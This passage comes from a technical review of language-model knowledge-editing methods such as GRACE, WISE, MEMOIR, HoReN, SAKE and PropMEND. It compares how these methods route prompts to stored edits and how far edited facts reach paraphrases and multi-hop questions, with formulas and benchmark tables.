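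When the radius is small enough to keep such prompts out, GRACE also misses almost all paraphrases of the edited prompts. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B, the model kept 99.7% of its answers about similar subjects but gave the new answer to only 0.2% of paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 99.6% and 0.3%. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap on other facts, with GRACE recalling 91.1% of them when every test question was itself an edit and 2.0% when it had to generalize.

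Changing the order of the distances helps more than changing the radius. PENME, the editor that Rizwan and colleagues propose, passes each activation through a small trained network before measuring distances. For an edited prompt x and another prompt z, the training loss is

½‖x − z‖² if z is a paraphrase, and ½ max(0, m − ‖x − z‖)² if it isn't

One part of the network's training loss pulls paraphrases towards the edited prompt, and the other pushes other prompts at least a distance m away. Each entry's radius is the distance to its farthest training paraphrase plus a small margin. With this network, the other prompt was closer to the edited prompt than the paraphrase was in 6.4% of cases in T5-small, 2.8% in GPT-2 XL and none in Llama 2. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 2 gave the new answer to 90.6% of paraphrases and kept 86.9% of its answers about similar subjects.

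PENME needs paraphrases and counterexamples for training, and its training transfers only partly to other kinds of question. Rizwan and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 CounterFact edits, froze it, and used it for edits it had not seen. In Llama 2, the paraphrase score was still 81.8% on new CounterFact edits. On zsRE questions, only 71.6% of unrelated answers stayed the same, compared with 98.7% when the network had trained on zsRE.

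### WISE: a second matrix with a threshold

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, also train the comparison, but WISE doesn't store a key for each edit. It copies the output matrix W of one MLP, in a middle-to-late layer, and writes all edits into the copy W′. For an activation a entering the matrix, it then calculates how much the edits would change the output:

Δ(a) = ‖(W′ − W)a‖

The model uses W′ if Δ(a) is greater than a threshold ε, and W otherwise. The threshold is the smallest value of Δ that WISE recorded for an edited prompt during editing. If W′ differed from W by a single ROME edit, Δ would be the size of the prompt's share times the length of the written vector, so WISE in effect turns the share into a yes-or-no decision about whether to use W′.

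The training loss has one term for producing the new answer and three for the routing:

max(0, Δ(unrelated) − α) + max(0, β − Δ(edited)) + max(0, γ − Δ(edited) + Δ(unrelated))

These terms push Δ below α (usually 5) for unrelated prompts and above β (usually 20) for edited ones, with a gap of at least γ (usually 10) between them. To reduce interference between edits, WISE divides them into groups, gives each group its own copy of the weights, trains a random fifth of the weights in each copy, and merges the copies.

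The routing terms protect unrelated answers but make some correct answers to paraphrased prompts less likely. In a test with 1,000 edits to LLaMA 2 7B, removing these terms lowered the share of unrelated answers preserved from 100% to 72% but raised the paraphrase score from 72% to 79%.

Routing also limits a version of WISE that keeps several side memories and picks one for each prompt. After 3,000 edits, it averaged 73%, but it would have averaged 82% if it had always picked the right memory. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 141 of 147 WISE edits passed an editing toolkit's own check, yet WISE scored only 66.7% when the model generated answers, because generation depends on the router. ROME and MEMIT, which have no router, both scored 83.7% in the same comparison.

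### MEMOIR: comparing which activations are largest

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, match prompts by a kind of fingerprint. MEMOIR averages the activations entering one MLP's output matrix over all tokens of the prompt and subtracts the average for 100 irrelevant prompts. It marks the k largest entries and shuffles their positions in a fixed way. The result is a mask M(x) of ones and zeros. The similarity between a new prompt x and an edited prompt xₑ is the share of marked positions they have in common:

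overlap(x, xₑ) = |M(x) ∩ M(xₑ)| / k

MEMOIR finds the edited prompt with the greatest overlap. If the overlap is at least τ, the layer's output becomes

Wa + Wₘ(M(xₑ) ⊙ a)

Here Wₘ is a separate matrix that contains the edits, and ⊙ sets the unmarked entries of a to zero. Each edit changes only the columns of Wₘ that its mask selects, so two edits interfere only where their masks overlap. If no stored mask is similar enough, the output is Wa.

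For Llama 3 8B, k is 4,096 out of 14,336 entries and the threshold τ is 0.4. Two random masks of this size would share about 29% of their marked positions, so the threshold is not far above chance, but it still separated the test prompts well. When Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed the matching step and used each prompt's own mask, the paraphrase score fell from 85% to 77%, and the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 100% to 68%.

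These are the scores on zsRE after 1,000 successive edits:

| Model and editor | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, GRACE | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, WISE | 77% | 72% | 100% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MEMOIR | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, GRACE | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, WISE | 70% | 67% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMOIR | 94% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, GRACE | 100% | 37% | 100% |
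| Llama 3 8B, WISE | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMOIR | 94% | 85% | 100% |

MEMOIR also performed well over longer series of edits. After 15,000 edits to Llama 3, it scored 87% on edited questions, 78% on paraphrases and 98% on unrelated questions.

GRACE's 37% in Llama 3 may overstate how many paraphrases matched. Before any editing, LLaMA 2 already scored 36% on the edited questions, and its paraphrase score after a single GRACE edit was also 36%. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) tested GRACE on the same dataset and the same Llama 3 model and found a paraphrase score of only 2%. The radius may explain part of this difference, since the 37% is the best result from three radii.

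### HoReN: matching by direction

Fang, Xie and Ran suspected that GRACE's distances depend too much on the length of the activations, which varies from prompt to prompt. Their editor, HoReN, keeps a codebook like GRACE's but scales every key and every new activation q to length 1. An entry matches if

q · kᵢ > c

so c is a threshold on the cosine. Before this comparison, HoReN moves q slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles. This step comes from Hopfield networks, in which an input gradually settles on a stored pattern:

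q ← normalize(0.9q + 0.1r), with r = normalize(Σᵢ pᵢkᵢ)

The weights pᵢ come from a softmax over the cosines, so a key much closer than the others dominates r. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the paraphrase score was 7% with GRACE-style matching, 33% with the cosine alone and 93% with both changes. Locality stayed at about 99%.

The second gain is surprisingly large for such a small step. With only one stored key, algebra shows that the step raises a cosine of 0.76 to about 0.80, which is one of the thresholds HoReN uses for Llama models. In that case, the step has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.76. It also moves a prompt about Melville just as far as an equally close prompt about Twain, so it can't correct their order. Most paraphrases in this test were probably just below the threshold, and a comparison with a lower threshold would show how much the Hopfield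 step adds.

### Why locality scores near 100% can mislead

In zsRE, the unrelated questions have almost nothing in common with the edits. One edit concerns the network that aired the German programme *Faszination Wissen*, and the question used to check locality is about when the English version of *Dragon Ball Super* comes out. The average word overlap with the edits is 0.08 for unrelated questions, compared with 0.32 for paraphrases. Almost any radius excludes these unrelated questions, just as it excludes the boiling point of water in the worked example.

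Scores are often lower when the test questions resemble the edits. HoReN kept 97 to 100% of the original answers in its zsRE tests, but only 63 to 68% on WikiBigEdit, whose locality questions share subjects and relations with the edits. Its paraphrase score there was 75 to 77%. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) likewise found that WISE did well on zsRE but worse on a dataset of counterfactual statements in which similar prompts require different facts.

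*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* reports a contrary result for WISE, which scored 85.5% on paraphrases and 100% on similar subjects after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B. A trained router can evidently separate many neighbours from paraphrases, perhaps because training changes Δ itself, whereas GRACE relies on the model's existing distances.

### SAKE and MEGA: steering behind a scope detector

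Some editors use a match to decide when to shift the model's activations towards a new answer. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, represent an edit by many prompts instead of one. For each edit, a language model writes about 100 paraphrases and, in tests of related facts, also some logical implications. SAKE records the last-layer vector at the final token for each prompt, first as the model normally processes it and then with added instructions that make the model give the new answer. It fits a linear map between the two sets of vectors:

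m(h) = Ah + b

The map gives the first set the same mean and covariance as the second, under the assumption that both are normally distributed. A scope detector decides when to use it. If μ is the centre of the edit's training prompts and e(x) represents the new prompt, SAKE applies the map when

‖e(x) − μ‖ < ε

In the reported experiments, e(x) is an embedding of the whole prompt, and ε is 6.75 for CounterFact and 5.3 or 5.5 for RippleEdits. A larger ε improves the paraphrase score but lowers the score for similar subjects, as in GRACE.

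MEGA, from Cao and colleagues, uses the same detector. They found that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to a new answer, so they shift activations there, for example in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, instead of only in the last layer. They reduce the activations to 512 dimensions before fitting the maps. The table shows their results for 120 edits each from CounterFact (the first three scores) and RippleEdits (the last two).

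| Model and editor | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Aliases | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, SAKE | 99% | 85% | 83% | 70% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEGA | 99% | 93% | 87% | 64% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAKE | 98% | 83% | 84% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEGA | 99% | 91% | 89% | 64% | 33% |

Both methods also worked on prompts that cast doubt on the new fact, with success rates of 92 to 100%, while ROME often failed. Presumably the detector still detects the question in such a prompt, and the shift comes late enough to override the prompt's influence.

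The low scores in the last column suggest that the detector often fails to distinguish prompts about different facts for the same subject. A question about Prince's mother shares his name and much of its wording with a question about his sibling, so both may fall within the same radius.

Scialanga and colleagues tested SAKE on all 885 edits in the popular-entity part of RippleEdits. It scored 55% on aliases in GPT-2 XL and 53% in Llama 2, and 50% and 44% on two-hop questions that name the edited subject. SAKE acts on the last layer, so the model can't use the new fact to look up a second one. The map has to produce the final answer directly, which it can do partly because its generated training prompts include implications of the edit. The alias scores may have a similar explanation, since some of those prompts could contain another name for the subject.

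### An edit to the entity or a match with a prompt

These editors mostly tie a fact to prompts that resemble the edited one. MEMOIR's mask averages over the whole prompt, HoReN's key summarises the last part of it, and SAKE's detector uses an embedding of all of it. The match therefore depends on the relation and the wording as well as the entity. The entity representation affects the match, because prompts about Twain are partly alike, but it doesn't need to contain the new fact.

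The point at which the edit acts supports this view. GRACE changes only the vector at the last token of the prompt, so in "Mark Twain was born in the city of", the vector at "Twain" stays the same. When a prompt matches, the basic form of PENME stops the model before the later layers and returns the stored answer as text.

WISE and MEMOIR are less clear-cut, since their added weights can also act at the name once a prompt has matched. But MEMOIR edits the 28th of 32 layers in the Llama models, and WISE usually edits at a similar depth. In Biran and colleagues' tests, LLaMA 2 7B typically reached the answer to a two-hop question well before those layers, so a fact that appears at the name this late is unlikely to help with a second step.

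The results on related questions fit this. In *Knowledge Updating?*, only WISE, of the ten editors tested, had any success on questions that require using the new fact, and it scored only about 10%. Hartvigsen and colleagues list the same limitation for GRACE. If an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

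Fang and colleagues suggest building HoReN's keys around the entities in a prompt as a possible improvement. If an editor read the key and wrote the value at the last token of the name, in an early layer, the original later layers could use the new fact. The codebook entry would then work much like a ROME edit, except that an activation would either match the key or not. An edit stored under "Mark Twain" would still apply to "Samuel Clemens" only if the two names produced similar enough keys.

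## Training methods meant to make inserted facts reach their consequences

Most editing methods store a new fact and leave the model to infer its consequences. If the new fact is that Mark Twain was born in Dublin, for example, one consequence is that the Liffey flows through his birthplace. Some training methods target such consequences directly by changing the loss on the model's internal vectors, the probabilities the model learns to imitate, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, or the training text.

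Better answers about consequences can have two explanations. The model may make Dublin available at Twain's name, where later layers can use it to look up the river, or it may have just learned "Liffey" as one more answer. To tell these apart, we can ask about a consequence that the training didn't cover, such as the mayor of Twain's birthplace. Having Dublin at the name should help with this question too, but a memorized "Liffey" should not. Weight grafting at the name would be a more direct test, but the evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from the models' answers.

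### Pulling a middle layer towards a later one

In their self-patching experiments, Dai and colleagues often recovered a failed two-hop answer by moving the vectors at an entity's name into the middle layers. Their training method, layer-wise self-distillation, tries to make this move permanent. It trains on questions about single facts and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = −log P(answer) + λ · (1/|T|) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(mid) − hᵢ(late)‖² / ‖hᵢ(late)‖²

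The sum covers the tokens T of the entity's name. The vector hᵢ(mid) comes from the layer halfway through the network, hᵢ(late) from the layer three quarters of the way through, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training treats the later vector as a fixed target, so the penalty changes only the layers up to the halfway point. It trains those layers to give the entity's vector the form it would otherwise reach later.

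The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions with λ = 1. The models never trained on such questions, and the experimenters moved no vectors during the test.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

This is a relative gain of about 95% for the Qwen models and 20% for the Llama models. All four still recalled about 98% of the single facts, but even the best model failed on four out of five two-hop questions. Qwen2.5-3B had gained more than this from writing out two reasoning steps after ordinary fine-tuning.

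Two controls on Qwen2.5-3B suggest that not just any extra penalty would have helped. Applying the penalty to the tokens just before the name gave 10.1% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for plain fine-tuning in the same set of runs. Applying it at the name but between two late layers (25 and 32 of 36) raised accuracy only to 11.7%.

Another of their pilot runs is harder to reconcile with the idea of moving stored facts to earlier layers. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 gave 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 gave 15.9%. Similarity between the two layers may matter more than the direction of the pull, perhaps because the same lookup can then work at several depths. However, pulling layer 18 towards layer 9 destroyed most of the model's recall of the single facts.

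The penalty did change the vectors at the name as intended. In two-hop questions, the squared distance between the middle and late vectors fell to about 0.1% of the late vector's squared length. The change could make new facts usable earlier or alter how the model processes all names. Testing the trained models on two-hop questions about facts from pretraining would help separate these effects.

### Why a definition works better in the prompt

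Models often use a fact better when it is in their prompt than when they learned it through fine-tuning. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, measured this difference with short definitions of new entities. For example, a model given a definition of *Dracula* as a horror series should prefer "scared" to "athletic" to follow "Dracula makes me feel".

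Fine-tuning GPT-Neo (1.3 billion weights) on the definition raised its accuracy on such multiple-choice questions from 34.1% to 57.7%, close to the 60.0% it reached with the definition in the prompt. However, its accuracy on questions about other entities fell from 34.1% to 18.3%.

The gap between fine-tuning and putting the definition in the prompt was much larger on real sentences from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity on missing words from 38.8 to 36.8, while the prompt lowered it to 22.5. Fine-tuning helped more when the missing words also appeared in the definition, lowering perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1. Fine-tuning had mostly made the definition's words more probable and had taught the model little about what they implied.

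### Imitating a model that has read the definition

Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, use the stronger performance with a prompt as a training target. Their method, a form of context distillation, works as follows:

1. A language model writes five continuations of the entity's definition, each of which mentions the entity.
2. A copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the definition followed by a continuation and gives a probability to every possible next token.
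3. The student, which is the model that the developer wants to update, reads the same continuation without the definition.
4. Training adjusts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token after the entity's name.

If d is the definition, c the continuation and ℓ the position where the name ends, the loss is

average over j > ℓ of KL(P_teacher(· | d, c₍<j₎) ‖ P_student(· | c₍<j₎))

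The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero wherever the definition makes no difference to the prediction. Elsewhere, the student also learns to predict words that the definition doesn't contain. For example, a definition that mentions Bangladesh raises the probability the teacher gives to "Dhaka", and training raises the student's probability too. The loss leaves out the tokens before the name, because at that point the student hasn't received the name that identifies the entity.

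These are the perplexities on Wikipedia sentences about entities from 2022, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-Neo 1.3B | LLaMA 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 28.9 | 8.9 |
| Distillation, continuations by the same model | 26.0 | 8.0 |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 25.3 | 7.8 |
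| Definition in the prompt | 21.9 | 7.2 |

The third row shows that extra text doesn't explain the improvement, since ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's continuations did no better than fine-tuning on the definition alone. On the easier multiple-choice questions, though, ordinary fine-tuning on the continuations did about as well as distillation, with GPT-Neo scoring 66.5% and 65.9% respectively.

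Padmanabhan and colleagues also swapped parts of the training material. GPT-Neo's perplexity rose to 33.6 when the teacher read the definition of a different entity, so the improvement depends on the right definition. Perplexity fell to 28.9 when the definition was right but the continuations were about other entities. Adding the right entity's name before these continuations lowered it to 26.7, which achieved about three quarters of the full improvement.

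The unrelated continuations couldn't have stated consequences of the definition, so the student must have learned about the definition from the teacher's probabilities. Adding the name doubled the benefit of these texts. This is good evidence that distillation ties the definition to the name, but it doesn't show whether the new weights act at the name or at later tokens that attend to it.

Distillation worked less well for replacing old facts. On 150 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, it scored 79.3% on efficacy and 68.0% on paraphrases, compared with ROME's 100% and 95.3%. Distillation also lowered a stricter neighbourhood score from 53.7% to 22.8%, although ROME lowered it further, to 13.8%.

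### Learning from the student's own answers

Several newer versions use on-policy distillation, in which training compares the student with the teacher on text the student wrote. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) to teach Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters from 2025. The student answered a question unaided, and a teacher with relevant material in its prompt supplied the target probabilities for each token of the answer.

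| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

One of the indirect questions is which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. It doesn't name a disaster, so storing facts at the disasters' names can't be enough to answer it. The teacher is also prompted to write out its thinking process. If the student learned to do the same, it could name the relevant disasters first and then reason from its own text. The 98% result is therefore strong evidence that the model can use the new facts, but weak evidence that it can combine them without writing out its reasoning.

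Other methods vary the same approach. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the teacher can be a different model, and training can update the teacher or leave it fixed. *MixSD* (2026) also distils a model into itself, to add facts while limiting harmful changes to its other predictions.

*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), however, found that learning from the student's own text worked consistently less well than learning from teacher-written text on two sets of questions about documents. It used documents with random codes that a model can't guess to trace the problem partly to the direction of the KL divergence.

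A student that gives the right digit of a code almost no probability learns it very slowly with KL(student ‖ teacher), because this direction weights each digit by the student's own probability. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 99% and one wrong digit 1%, while the student gives them 0.1% and 99.9%. The gradient on the right digit's score before softmax has a size of only 0.011 with KL(student ‖ teacher), compared with 0.989 with KL(teacher ‖ student). Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with KL(student ‖ teacher) but got the best results with KL(teacher ‖ student). *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* adjusts both the direction and the source of the text for each token, depending on how much the student and teacher disagree.

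### Training a second network to change the gradient

MEND trains its second network, which computes the weight change for a new fact, to make the edited model answer paraphrases correctly. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, train it on consequences instead. For each fact f in the training set, they do the following:

1. They compute the gradient of −log P(f), as ordinary fine-tuning would.
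2. The second network transforms this gradient, and the result changes the model's weights from W to W′.
3. The changed model answers questions q₁ to qₙ about consequences of f, and its errors train the second network.

The loss for the second network is

−(c/n) Σᵢ log P_W′(aᵢ | qᵢ) + KL(P_W ‖ P_W′)

Here aᵢ is the correct answer to qᵢ, c is a constant, and the last term limits how much the answers to unrelated questions change. Once the second network is trained, a developer only has to supply the text of a new fact, not questions about its consequences.

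Liu and colleagues split the RippleEdits questions by whether the answer appears in the injected sentence. On questions where it does, Llama 3.2 1B scored about 76% after either fine-tuning or PropMEND. On the rest, it scored 9.2% before any update, 7.8% after fine-tuning and 22.4% after PropMEND, the same as with the fact in the prompt. Fine-tuning helped only when the model could repeat something from the training sentence, which a single average would have hidden.

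They then built a more controlled test in which each new fact linked an invented person or company to three real entities, such as the countries where someone was born, worked and retired. The model had to answer questions such as what currency is used in the country where that person was born. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, split by whether the real entities and the relations in the questions had appeared in the second network's training.

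| Test questions | Fine-tuning | PropMEND | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 12.0% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| New entities | 9.6% | 34.7% | 59.4% |
| New relations | 12.0% | 33.3% | 58.6% |
| New entities and new relations | 11.2% | 17.7% | 51.9% |

If PropMEND only stored the country at the person's name in a form the model could use, the model should do about equally well on familiar and new relations, because it already knows facts about the country. The large drop on new relations suggests that the second network has partly learned to write likely answers in advance. Given a story that mentions South Korea, it might link the person directly to Seoul and the Korean language. The 33.3% for new relations is still well above fine-tuning's 12.0%, so some of what the network writes must be useful more generally.

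Scaling up the method gave a similar result. With 30,000 training facts instead of 4,000 and a second network about 20 times larger, accuracy rose to 98.5% on familiar entities and relations but stayed at 17.8% when both were new.

PropMEND relied heavily on training with questions about a fact's consequences. In a version that edits fewer layers, replacing those questions with paraphrases of the fact lowered accuracy on familiar entities and relations from 56.7% to 10.6%. PropMEND changes only the upper half of the model's 28 layers, and Shi found that a country's representation must appear early to help with a second hop. This is another reason to suspect that PropMEND stores some consequences directly, although changes in the upper half could still act at the entity's name.

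### Exercises that use the new fact

Changing the training text can remove shortcuts, as rewording and reordering do for biographies. A related problem is that a model edited with a whole passage may recall a fact only after the sentences that preceded it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, found that Qwen2.5-7B predicted later sentences more easily even before editing, and even when the sentences were shuffled. During editing, they therefore randomly shift the positions that attention assigns to the preceding sentences. This improved recall of individual facts with five editing methods, but it doesn't train the model to use those facts.

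*CaKE* adds exercises in which the model has to use the new fact. Its starting point is a comparison of two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with ones it consistently failed. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the final token in 67.8% of the first group but only 17.7% of the second. To teach a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, CaKE trains it on three kinds of text:

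- Several wordings of the fact itself.
- Exercises that refer to the person indirectly. They assign clothes of different colours to three people and ask for the citizenship of the person in green.
- Exercises that use the new country for another step. They say that Japan appears on page 6 of a book and ask on which page the person's country of citizenship appears.

The second kind teaches the model to retrieve the fact late in the network, after working out who the person is. The third teaches it to retrieve the country early enough to use it. CaKE tries to make the fact available on both routes instead of moving it entirely onto the name. It updates the model by ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA in all layers.

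The clothes and page numbers are temporary details made up for each exercise. They never state, for example, the capital of Japan, so the model can't learn that consequence from them. The table compares CaKE with LoRA training on the plain facts, using questions from MQuAKE-CF:

| Model | Single facts, plain LoRA | Single facts, CaKE | Multi-hop questions, plain LoRA | Multi-hop questions, CaKE |
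|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 90.6% | 27.6% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 90.6% | 24.9% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.1% | 93.5% | 53.2% | 65.4% |

In the two smaller models, plain LoRA didn't reliably teach even the single facts, so comparing its low multi-hop scores with CaKE's exaggerates the benefit of CaKE's exercises. The 70B model is a fairer test because it learned the single facts equally well with both methods, and CaKE still improved its multi-hop accuracy by 12 percentage points over plain LoRA.

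The exercises also train the model to answer "Japan" in more situations, which would help with any multi-hop question whose answer is the new object. The locality tests used four general benchmarks, which can't show whether the model now wrongly says that other people are Japanese citizens. Measuring accuracy on similar subjects would help rule this out.

### Stating the consequences in the training text

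The simplest way to teach a consequence is to include it in the training text, for example by writing that the Liffey flows through Twain's birthplace. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested whether such examples also help with people for whom no consequence is stated. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on reworded and reordered biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. Some of these people also appeared in two-hop statements, such as a sentence giving the birthday of someone's friend. The rest appeared only in biographies, and their friends and enemies came from the same group.

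They tried nine formats for the additional text. It consisted of ordinary sentences, data triples or both, and it either named the bridge entity (here, the friend) or left it out. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on questions about 75% of the first group and tested it on the remaining people. The table shows two-hop accuracy for five of the formats:

| Two-hop text in pretraining | People in the two-hop text | People only in biographies |
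|---|---|---|
| Sentences that leave out the bridge entity | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Triples that leave out the bridge entity | 71% | 1% |
| Triples that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| All four kinds | 76% | 1% |

No format helped the second group, although the models still answered 37 to 97% of direct questions about them, depending on the format. A Llama-style model gave much the same result on two-hop questions. Without the additional text, larger GPT-2 models, with up to 774 million weights, also stayed at about 1% for people who appeared only in biographies.

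Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. The difference between the formats supports this. If a sentence names the friend, the model can predict the birthday from that name, so it has to connect the birthday to the first person only when the text leaves the friend's name out. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed near 1%, even for people in the two-hop text, as we would expect if the models had mostly stored two-hop answers.

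A difference in bridge entities may explain why these results seem to conflict with PropMEND's, in which the edited model answered two-hop questions about invented people who had appeared only in the injected fact. In Karmim and colleagues' second group, the bridge entity was a friend whom the model had also never seen in a two-hop statement. In the PropMEND tests, it was a real country or another well-known entity, which the model had probably seen in many such statements during pretraining. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also found that two-hop success depended on whether the second fact had already served as a second hop in training.

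Teaching a model that Mark Twain was born in Dublin is closer to the PropMEND case, because the model already learned about Dublin and its river in pretraining. Teaching it two facts about a company founded last month is closer to Karmim and colleagues' second group. A developer may then need to train on both facts and on examples that use the second fact as a second hop.
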